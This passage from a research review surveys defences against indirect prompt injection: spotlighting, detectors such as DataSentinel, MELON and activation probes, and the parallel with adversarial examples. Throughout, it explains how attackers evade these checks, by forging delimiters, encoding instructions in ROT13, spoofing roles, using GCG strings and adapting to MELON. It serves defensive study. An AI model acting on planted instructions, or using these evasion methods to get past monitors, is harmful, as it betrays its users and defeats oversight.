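The omissions are a predictable result of the training targets. Wallace and colleagues' data for misaligned instructions, Meta-SecAlign, SecOPD and activation consistency training all teach a model to behave as it would if the planted text weren't there. That is the right behavior when Dana wants a summary of the email and the planted text is about Lisbon, but a translation should include the Lisbon line.

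As a partial remedy, Hermon and colleagues used DPO to train the defended 8B model to prefer processing planted text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over following it. On document editing, which they had left out of this training, the share of planted text the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%. The model still followed planted questions less than 1% of the time. However, the benchmark has no adaptive attacks, so the change could have made the model easier for a determined attacker to hijack.

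Where a model can't tell whether a line is dangerous, the best choice depends on what each mistake would cost. If $\alpha$ is the probability that the line is unsafe, $C_{\text{sec}}$ is the cost of a hijack and $C_{\text{fid}}$ is the cost of losing a harmless line, the model should drop the line when

$$\alpha > \frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}$$

For an assistant that can make payments, a hijack might do 99 times as much harm as a lost line, so the assistant should drop any line with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. For a translation tool that can't access anything else, a lost line might do four times as much harm as a hijack, so the threshold would be 80%. A developer who trains one model for both uses must either choose a threshold that is wrong for at least one of them or find a way to let each application set its own.

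## Marking, filtering and checking untrusted text

Most developers who build on a language model rent it from another company and can't retrain it. They can still change how the supplier's email looks to Dana's assistant, use a separate program to decide whether the assistant receives it, or check whether the email has changed what the assistant does. A company that runs its own model can also look for signs of an injection in the model's activations.

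### Marking the data

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed marking untrusted text throughout. Their software transforms the retrieved text, then adds a description of the transformation to the system prompt, along with an instruction never to obey anything in the transformed text.

They tried three transformations. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the email. Datamarking replaces every space with a rare character, so Dana's assistant reads "Parts^will^arrive^on^Thursday". Encoding converts the whole email to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and the model decodes the email as it works.

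The test set had 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an instruction to forget the task and reply with one keyword. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a warning in the system prompt barely helped, and delimiters cut the attack success rate from about 60% to about 30%. With datamarking, the rate was 3.1% when the model summarised documents and 8.0% when it answered questions about them. With encoding, the rates were 0.0% and 1.8% respectively.

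These figures from 2023 models make the defence look somewhat better than it was. Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole response, so a good summary with the Lisbon sentence at the end would have counted as a failed attack. They say a looser count showed the same trends. GPT-3.5 Turbo also did much worse at ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, so some injections may have failed because the model couldn't read them. GPT-4 decoded text reliably, and Hines and colleagues recommend using encoding only with the most capable models.

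They also explain how an attacker who knows the transformation can get round it. He can type the closing delimiter, or write an instruction without spaces if the marks replace spaces. If the software encodes text with ROT13, which swaps each letter for the one 13 places along, he can write his instruction in ROT13 and the software will turn it into plain English. They therefore advise against delimiters and suggest choosing a new random marker for every request and inserting it at random places. An attacker has a $1/N^k$ chance of guessing a marker of $k$ characters drawn from a set of $N$. For five characters from a set of 20, that is one in 3.2 million.

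Even an unforgeable marker works only if the model treats marked text differently, and Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why it does. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers an explanation. Google inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body, and found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger injections. If that is right, the markers garble the attacker's wording more than they label its source, and the attacker can look for wording that survives. Google's researchers expected the defence to do poorly in some languages.

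Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to early telephone networks, which sent control tones and voices over the same line at different frequencies. The different frequencies prevented accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to generate the tones and make free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, which current language models don't have.

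*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists spotlighting as one of several layers of defense. Microsoft now also offers it commercially to other developers as part of its Prompt Shields service.

Prompt sandwiching is an even simpler method that repeats the user's request after the data. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried it. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with several other defences on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo, using four attacks fixed in advance. All figures are percentages. The last column covers the attack that worked best on the undefended agent, and the bottom row is the paper's own method, which runs the agent a second time.

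| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success, average | Attack success, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 69.1 | 16.1 | 51.0 |
| Delimiters | 82.5 | 69.8 | 13.4 | 43.6 |
| Repeated request | 83.5 | 77.9 | 9.2 | 28.9 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 38.1 | 21.3 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o as detector | 81.4 | 20.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| MELON | 68.0 | 58.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

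Repeating the request adds almost no overhead and helps the agent finish its tasks, but the strongest attack still succeeded in more than a quarter of cases.

### Classifiers and context

A classifier scores how likely a piece of retrieved text is to contain an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software removes the text or stops the agent. Zhu and colleagues tried an existing version of DeBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuned to detect injections. They also tried asking GPT-4o whether the text contained malicious instructions. The agent stopped whenever either detector raised an alarm.

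DeBERTa raised a false alarm on 60 of the 97 tasks that involved no attack. GPT-4o raised none but missed many injections. The agent completed the user's task in 20.8% of attacked cases, which was possible only when the detector missed the injection. Most of those injections still failed.

Stopping the agent also gives an attacker an easy way to sabotage it. Anyone who can email Dana can keep her assistant from summarising a message by putting an obvious injection in it.

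More training data would not fix every error, because whether a sentence is an attack can depend on where it appears. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account, which is harmless from the user but an attack in a retrieved document. Emails also contain many instructions meant for the person reading them. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a professor's email about how to hand in homework, which an ordinary detector may flag although no model would act on it.

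Suppose 1,000 emails each ask the reader to send a signed form to some address, and in ten of them the address belongs to an attacker. A classifier that can't distinguish the attacker's addresses from the others has to treat all 1,000 emails alike, so it either flags them all and raises 990 false alarms or flags none and misses ten attacks. To do better, it would need data on who sent each email, what Dana asked for and which addresses her company uses.

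It can even be unclear whether a model should follow an instruction. Hines and colleagues describe "accidental" injections, in which a model acts on an instruction that its author meant for a human reader. If the supplier's email asks Dana to confirm the new date and her assistant does so unprompted, the assistant has followed an injected instruction even though nobody intended an attack.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

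Attacks are common in benchmarks and probably rare in most people's mail. Suppose a company's agents read a million documents, of which 100 contain an injection, and the detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. It catches 99 injections and misses one. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 documents, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The probability that a flagged document contains an injection is

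$$P(\text{injected} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.98\%$$

About 101 of every 102 alarms are false. A perfect detection rate would catch only one more attack and would not reduce the number of false alarms. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 10,000.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the software responds to them. If it silently drops flagged documents, the company loses 1% of its clean ones. If it asks the user for permission, Dana sees about a hundred pointless warnings for each useful one and will probably learn to click through them. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, expect developers to abandon a detector that raises too many false alarms.

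### Tracing instructions and removing passages

Kang and colleagues try to avoid flagging harmless instructions by checking which instructions the model is about to follow. Their system, IntentGuard, works with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The software supplies the first words of the reasoning so that the model continues by listing the instructions it is about to follow. Before the model finishes reasoning, the software makes it revise the list.

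A matching program then compares each listed instruction with overlapping stretches of the prompt. If one matches a stretch of untrusted text closely enough, the software either asks the user for confirmation or deletes that stretch and runs the model again. In Dana's case, "end the summary with the Lisbon sentence" would match the supplier's email, and the software would remove the line. The request to confirm by Wednesday would stay, provided the model hadn't listed it as an instruction to follow.

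IntentGuard fails if the model follows an instruction without listing it, or words it so differently that the program finds no match. Kang and colleagues argue that an attacker has to add further instructions to cause either failure, and that the model will tend to list those too. In their own tests with adaptive attacks, the attacks' success rate in one web-browsing setting fell from 100% to 8.5%. Some users want an agent to work through a to-do list in an email, and the researchers think the only secure way to allow this is for the user to mark that text as trusted.

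Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, don't try to recognise attacks at all. Their filter keeps only the passages that are relevant to the user's question. It splits the retrieved text into passages of at least 50 characters and converts the question and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for the set of passages $C$ that maximises

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1-\text{sim}(q, C)^2\big) - \alpha\,\text{Var}(C)$$

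where $\text{sim}(q,C)$ is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen passages, $\text{Var}(C)$ measures how much the passages differ from one another, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty. A similarity of 0.6 makes the first term 0.22, while a similarity of 0.1 makes it only 0.005. If the question is about the architect of a building, a planted request for a shoe advertisement has little chance of staying in.

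On documents of about 4,000 words, fixed attacks succeeded at most 3.31% of the time, but an attacker who knew the whole algorithm raised the rate to 23.20%. An injection on the same topic as the question is harder to filter out. Phan and colleagues tested the method mostly on questions with a specific answer. It is less suited to requests like "summarise this email", because they have no topic of their own and a summary can't include text the filter has removed.

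### A hidden task

Another way to find an injection is to let it hijack a separate model that can't do harm. In known-answer detection, the software generates a random key and tells this model to repeat the key and ignore the retrieved document that follows. If the key is missing from the output, something in the document probably kept the model from following its instructions, so the software flags the document. The attacker may know everything about this procedure except the key.

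An ordinary model is a mediocre detector because it sometimes ignores injections that the assistant would follow. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the detecting model to be easier to hijack. Their training alternates between two steps. The first uses GCG to search for a string that makes injections work on the assistant while the detecting model still repeats the key. The second makes the detecting model less likely to repeat the key when it reads those injections and more likely when it reads clean text.

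DataSentinel missed at most 7% of injections of any existing type, compared with up to 21% for known-answer detection with an ordinary model. Its false-alarm rate was close to zero, compared with up to 10%. But the main tests used only 100 clean texts for each of seven tasks. Even with no false alarms on 700 texts, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%, or about 4,000 false alarms in a million documents. The texts were also mostly short, such as text messages and sentences from film reviews, and contained far fewer instructions than the emails in a working inbox. DataSentinel's model is trained to be easily distracted by instructions, so it could do worse on those emails.

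DataSentinel can miss attacks that don't change the task. For example, a spammer can alter a message until a spam filter wrongly passes it, without giving any instruction. Liu and colleagues found DataSentinel less effective in such cases. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* about investigators who use language models to examine seized devices. If a suspect plants a false statement instead of an instruction, DataSentinel has nothing to detect. Strictly speaking, this is deception rather than prompt injection, and it doesn't always work. The paper cites a test of eight code-review models in which planted comments saying the code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts.

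Keeping the key secret stops the attacker from printing it himself, but he can still look for an injection that the assistant follows and the detecting model ignores. Attackers who adapted to DataSentinel have since found such injections.

### A second run without the user's request

MELON, in the bottom row of the table, detects injections by their effect on the agent's actions. The assistant's actions should depend on Dana's request. If it would take the same action without her request, the instruction for that action probably came from somewhere else.

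Each time a tool returns a result, the software runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral prompt to summarise the tool results and carry out any instructions in them. The software records every tool call from the second run and compares these calls with the ones the agent is about to make in the first. If two calls are similar enough, it stops the agent before the call goes through. The comparison is approximate so that small changes in wording don't hide a match. For emails, it covers only the recipient.

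Suppose Dana asks for a summary of her messages, and one of them contains an instruction to forward her password-reset emails to a stranger. If the injection works in both runs, the agent tries to email the stranger each time, and the software stops the agent. If it works only in the second run, the agent can carry on with the summary.

MELON has the lowest attack success rates in the table, but it roughly doubles the number of model calls, and the agent completes fewer ordinary tasks. It raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues consider such requests real security risks, but a user who wants the to-do list done will see the false alarms as failures. A more routine request could also trigger a false alarm. If the supplier asks for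 confirmation and Dana tells her assistant to confirm, both runs may send an email to the supplier, and MELON would then block a reply Dana asked for.

MELON compares only tool calls, so it would miss the Lisbon line. Of 66 attacks that evaded it on three models, 48 likewise achieved their goal through the agent's written answer, for instance by recommending an expensive purchase. Comparing the text as well raised the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o from 1.0% to 17.3%, because the agent often phrased its answers differently in the two runs, even when it had obeyed the injection in both.

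Zhu and colleagues call their defence "provable", on the basis of a bound for a version with $n$ different neutral prompts. If the average similarity score is $\mu$ when there is an injection and the threshold is $\theta$, the probability of missing the injection is at most

$$e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}$$

With 100 prompts, an average of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, the bound is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. But it assumes that the prompts fail independently, although they all run on the same model and read the same injection. It also assumes that an attacker can't lower $\mu$. An injection that takes effect only when the user has made a certain kind of request would lower it, because the second run doesn't contain the request. Attackers who adapted to MELON have succeeded far more often than the table suggests.

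### Reading the model's activations

All these detectors work from text or tool calls. A company that runs its own model can instead look at the activations while the model reads. *Get my drift?* (2024) describes a detector called TaskTracker, which records the activations $h$ once after the model has read the user's task and again after it has read the data too. The difference is

$$\Delta = h(\text{task and data}) - h(\text{task})$$

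A classifier learns to tell whether a change in the model's activations came from clean data or from data containing an injection. When Dana's assistant reads a delivery date, its activations should change much as they do for other clean emails, but an instruction to do something else should change them differently. Because the classifier learns from examples of injections, it could miss an unfamiliar attack.

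According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which covers the model's capabilities and risks, many of the company's products use probes to inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Edelman and colleagues describe these as linear probes on the model's activations.

In one of the card's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The probes cut the share of successful attempts by about 70% on two models using extended reasoning, from 0.56% to 0.18% on Opus 5 and from 7.03% to 2.09% on the older Opus 4.8. But on Claude Mythos 5 the rate hardly changed, from 0.45% to 0.41%. The attacker had learned its methods against earlier models, so the test doesn't show how well the probes would work against attacks designed to evade them. The results also don't include how often the probes flag harmless tool results.

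The role probes of Edelman and colleagues need no examples of attacks. The software that assembles the prompt can always identify which text came from a tool, so the probe only has to estimate which role the model assigns to each token. If the model seems to treat part of a tool result as the user's text, the software raises an alarm. The probes worked best when trained on conversations made of random tokens, so that they could learn only from the message structure.

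Edelman and colleagues tested the role probes on new role-spoofing attacks that had succeeded against the model at least once in eight runs. They limited the false-alarm rate to between 0% and 1%, a sensible range because attacks are rare. The role probes detected more of these attacks than probes trained on realistic injections, and more than the best of over 100 versions modelled on the earlier probes by Ye and colleagues. They also detected the injections that had evaded the simpler check of asking the model who was speaking.

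These probes detect only impersonation. If Dana's assistant recognizes that the Lisbon line came from the supplier but obeys it anyway, the role it assigns matches the true one, so the probe detects no mismatch.

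## What prompt injection shares with adversarial examples

Image classifiers have a similar weakness, which researchers had studied for nine years before prompt injection had a name. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows how a classifier works can calculate changes to an input that make the classifier mislabel it. Around the same time, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks misclassify photographs after changes too small for people to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

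Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, regard prompt injection as an instance of the same problem as adversarial examples. If they are right, the record of defences against adversarial images gives some idea of what to expect from injection defences. The equations for the two problems look similar, but some of the terms differ in ways that matter.

### Attacking an image

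The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. Each photograph $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and has a correct label $y$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to make the classifier $f_\theta$ do as badly as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The loss $L$ is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and $\theta$ is the classifier's weights. The norm $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any one number. Researchers usually set the limit $\varepsilon$ at 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. An image of a cat should still look like a cat after a change that small, so any other label is a mistake.

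Changes this small can still add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the total is positive. An attacker who moves every number by 8/255 in the harmful direction shifts the total by $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.96$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.02. A classifier can therefore handle random noise and still fail against an attacker who knows its weights.

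For a deep network, the attacker finds the harmful direction by calculating the gradient, which shows for each number in the image whether raising it would raise the loss. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), as a series of small steps:

$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

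Each step moves every number by $\alpha$, for example 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss. The projection, "proj", then cuts back any change that exceeds the limit.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues built this attack into training. Their version of adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst change the attacker can find:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

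The inner maximum is the attack, which the software reruns on each batch of images as the weights change. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each round of training with ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as usual.

### Writing injection in the same form

For an injection, let $u$ be Dana's request, $d$ the genuine contents of the supplier's email and $a$ the text that the attacker adds to it. The attacker's problem is then

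$$\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{u} \big[ P_\theta(\text{attacker's goal} \mid u,\; d \oplus a) \big]$$

where $d \oplus a$ is the email with the attacker's text in it, and $A$ is the set of all texts he could put there. The formula averages over $u$ because the supplier has to write his email before he knows what Dana will ask. An image attacker normally has the exact picture in front of him, so in this respect injection is harder.

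Adversarial training against injections would look like this:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{u,d} \Big[ \max_{a \in A} L\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid u,\; d \oplus a),\; y^*(u,\; d \oplus a)\big) \Big]$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct response. In the image version, the size limit is supposed to ensure that the attacker can't change the correct label $y$. In prompt injection, the correct response depends on the attacker's text. Dana's summary should change if the supplier changes "Thursday" to "Friday", but not if he adds the Lisbon line. If Dana wants a translation, it should include the Lisbon line. We can't distinguish these cases by measuring how much the email has changed.

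The set $A$ also has no natural limit. Nobody compares the supplier's email with an unaltered original, so the attacker can write a paragraph or ten pages. Tokens are discrete, so he can swap one for another but can't change it slightly, as he could change a pixel by 8/255. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, and no defender can train on more than a tiny fraction of them.

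The two attacks also differ in what counts as success. An image attack usually succeeds if the classifier picks any of the nine wrong labels. An injection that forwards Dana's password-reset emails has to make the model produce one particular tool call with the right address, sometimes after several other calls have succeeded. This is harder to achieve, but the greater freedom in choosing $a$ probably more than makes up for it.

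### How image defences failed

Many early defences tried to detect adversarial examples. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten such detectors and defeated all of them, mostly by changing the attack's objective so that it fooled both the classifier and the detector.

Other defences seemed to work because they made the gradient useless, which researchers call gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. For example, a defence might add random noise to each image so that the gradient points in a different direction every time. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples, although they still exist and an attacker can find them by searching in another way. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defence papers from the ICLR conference and found that seven relied on masking, a count that *MUTEN* (2021) also cites. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and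 one partly. The remaining two used forms of adversarial training.

By 2020 many developers of defences knew that they should test against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they examined, even though most of the developers had tried to do such tests. One defence was a group of networks that voted together, which its developers had tested with only ten steps of PGD and similar attacks. Tramèr and colleagues suspected from the start that more steps, or a different kind of attack, would work much better.

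A more recent case shows how a defence's score can fall as attacks improve. In 2024 two researchers proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which combines a network's predictions on several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the published code and attacked 100 test images. The table gives its robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that it still classified correctly.

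| Attack on CIFAR-10 images | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9 |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks | 61.8 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 |
| The same, worked out on a copy without the voting rule that masks gradients | 32.6 |
| The same, averaging the gradient over the random noise | 27.5 |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3 |

None of these techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues say that breaking a defence now takes only the careful use of known ideas. One of the defence's creators found that a bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack allowed changes ten times larger than the limit, so attack results need checking too.

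Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up against attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image defences with AutoAttack and lowers a score if someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.71%, for a model that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. The 2018 model by Madry and colleagues scored 44.04%, and an ordinary classifier scored 0%. Four of the listed defences scored below 2%, including two published at major conferences. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best score was 42.66%.

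After more than ten years of work on a toy problem, an attacker can still make the best classifier fail on about a quarter of the images. The protection also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, and found the robust ones 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average on these images. Injection defences can similarly interfere with ordinary use, as the needless refusals and lost data described earlier show.

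More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from the models they trained that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. In a small study, people also got only about 90% of the attacked images right, because the attack had made the rest stop looking like their original labels. So even with images, limiting the size of the change doesn't always keep the correct answer the same.

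A few image defences come with a mathematical proof that no change within a set limit can fool the classifier on certain images. One on the leaderboard has such a proof for 32.24% of the test images, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered ones correctly. These proofs require a limit on what the attacker can do, so they don't apply to an attacker who can write anything. A defence that restricts the agent's tools can offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the model processes the text.

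The image attackers in these studies usually had the classifier's weights, whereas the supplier has little more than Dana's email address, so the studies' success rates are weak evidence of how often real injections work. The studies are more useful as a lesson about testing, because competent researchers repeatedly reported a robust defence that someone who tried harder then broke. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) warned that language-model defences could go the same way, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) repeated the warning. Adaptive attacks on injection defences have since largely proved both papers right.

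### Cues that predict well and are easy to change

A good classifier can depend on patterns that people can't see, because training rewards it for using anything that predicts the label. Some of these predictive patterns are faint, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave this explanation in their 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

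With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst change allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature, in this account, meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training only tests the first.

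To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of, for example, a dog, altered it slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, so to a person the labels looked wrong. A new classifier trained only on these images got about 63% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so the visible content of the training images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still got about 44% right, so the slight alterations must have contained real features of the classes named in the labels.

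The account doesn't cover every case. Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful about ordinary images, which suggests that some adversarial examples exploit flaws in the classifier rather than useful patterns in its training data.

Role cues fit the same definitions surprisingly well. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a message from the user and $-1$ for a tool result, and suppose a model guesses the role from style and is right 95% of the time. The usefulness of this cue is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. Now let an attacker rewrite the tool results, but not the user's messages, so that style gives the wrong answer on every tool result. If half the messages come from tools, the average becomes

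$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times (-1) = -0.05$$

A cue that was almost perfect in training now misleads the model slightly more often than it helps. In the experiments on role cues, models similarly relied on cues that an attacker can forge.

The parallel gives some reason for optimism. Nobody has found a simple signal that identifies a cat in a photograph and that an attacker can't alter, but the special tokens in a conversation are such a signal for roles. A model that learned to rely only on them would identify every role correctly, with or without an attacker. It could still obey the wrong speaker despite identifying the role correctly, and the account by Ilyas and colleagues doesn't explain that failure.

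Role cues are also visible, unlike the faint patterns added to images. In this respect some injections are closer to fraud than to adversarial images, since a person who read a message claiming to be from Dana might believe it too.

### Searching for attacks in text

The closest text equivalent of an adversarial image is a string of tokens found using gradients. The best-known method, GCG, comes from a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, who used it for jailbreaks. It starts with an arbitrary string at the end of the prompt. It then uses the gradient to find single-token swaps that might make the attacker's preferred response more likely, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The result usually looks like gibberish. Some strings found on open models also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers didn't have.

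Gradient attacks are much slower on text than on images. A gradient gives the best direction for a very small change, but the smallest possible change to a text is replacing one token with another, which can alter the model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 model queries each, or 256,000 in total, to produce a string of only 20 tokens. They think gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly.

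Because of this, a failed gradient attack is weaker evidence that a defence works for text than for images. PGD reliably breaks an undefended image classifier, so when it fails on a defended one, the tester has to find out whether the defence works or merely masks the gradient. On text, GCG can fail because the search was too short or unlucky, and a defence that does stop it may not stop other attacks.

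In image research, according to Nasr and colleagues, the best attackers wrote a short program and let it run, because no one can choose 3,072 tiny changes by hand. With language models, however, skilled people routinely find attacks that automated methods miss, as they do in most other areas of computer security. A person can invent a plausible reason for an instruction and adjust the story after each failure. Language models trained as attackers, like those used against the defences in the earlier sections, are now taking over some of this work.

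Many injections need no search, and the Lisbon line is an ordinary sentence that anyone could write. An adversarial image exploits a difference between what a person and a classifier see, whereas a person and the model read the Lisbon line the same way and differ only over whether to act on it. A filter that rejects improbable text might catch a GCG string, but it would let the Lisbon line through. Such a filter can also miss optimised text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tried one on strings from BEAST, a search method that favours likely tokens, and the strings they sampled got past it.

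### Why progress is hard to measure

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the move from images to language models has made these problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They list seven difficulties and find six of them in prompt injection. The exception is telling one piece of training data from another, which matters more for privacy research.

It is harder to judge whether an attack succeeded on a language model than on an image classifier. For an image, a program compares two labels. For a free-form response, researchers often ask another language model, which can make mistakes or be manipulated by the attack. If the defence contains a filter similar to this judge, both will miss the same cases, and the defence will look better than it is. This is less of a problem for prompt injection than for jailbreaking, as Rando and colleagues partly acknowledge, because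 many injections aim at an action that fixed code can check, as in the AgentDojo benchmark. But AgentDojo has to simulate the mailbox and the bank, and every new task takes work to build.

A defence also has to leave the model useful, which is hard to measure because no single test set covers everything people do with a language model. Developers may also change the closed models that most people use without notice, so a success rate measured in March may no longer apply in June.

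When they wrote, few open models used tools well enough for researchers to run repeatable tests. The results on Qwen3.6-27B show that this has changed.

Rando and colleagues answer critics who say that the field has moved on from toy problems to real ones and that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that the average attack may fail more often now, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, which is what matters against a determined attacker. They want researchers who are trying to understand the problem to study small, precisely defined versions of it, like the common task that the 8/255 limit gave image researchers.

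SEP, which uses planted questions with one-word answers, comes close to such a version for prompt injection. As with the 8/255 perturbation limit, success on SEP may not carry over to other settings, and SecOPD's results suggest that agents may be one of them.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

If neither adversarial training nor filters solve the problem, making models larger still might. Howe and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters as classifiers, for tasks such as spotting spam. They then attacked the models with GCG and other methods that add a string to the input, counting only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

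Without safety training, larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model in the Pythia family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In a separate test of whether chat models refuse harmful requests, larger models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training.

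Howe and colleagues then gave both attacker and defender more computing power. Larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, but more computation overall, because each example takes more to process. For every model size, the attacker's success rate rose when both sides doubled their computation, so the defender would have to add computation faster than the attacker to keep up. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they think that defence could win in the long run if that continues. Extending these results from classifiers to agents, and from strings of tokens to readable injections, is a long extrapolation. For current agents, the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues suggested that training matters more than size.

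Longer reasoning has produced more encouraging results. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, use more computation before answering, without adversarial training for the tasks tested. Across a variety of attacks, the success rate fell as reasoning increased, in many cases to nearly zero. The researchers also report important exceptions, and attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

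*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found much the same for injections on open models. With a larger budget of reasoning tokens, the models generally did better on SEP, while their resistance to harmful requests hardly changed. This makes sense if reasoning gives a model time to check what the user asked for, which helps it ignore an injected question but doesn't help when the user's own request is harmful. More reasoning made the models less robust when an attacker could see the reasoning and benefit from information leaked in it.

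*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. It argues that the closer an attacked input is to the training data, the better the model can apply its instructions to it. Tests on models that read both images and text, with different amounts of adversarial training, supported this. On that view, reasoning can supplement adversarial training but not replace it.

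Results from 2026 fit that interpretation. Reasoning did not protect the undefended models that Shah and colleagues attacked, or those that Ye and colleagues fooled with imitated reasoning. Neither study varied the length of the reasoning, so longer reasoning might have helped. But while a model reasons about an email, the attacker's text is still in its context, and the attacker can write that text anticipating that the model will reason about it.

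## How adaptive attacks defeat published defences

A developer who publishes a defence has to settle its design before anyone attacks it. An attacker can then read the paper, run the code and keep changing the injected text until it gets past the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, is named after this order, which explains much of the gap between the attack success rates that developers report and those that attackers reach later.

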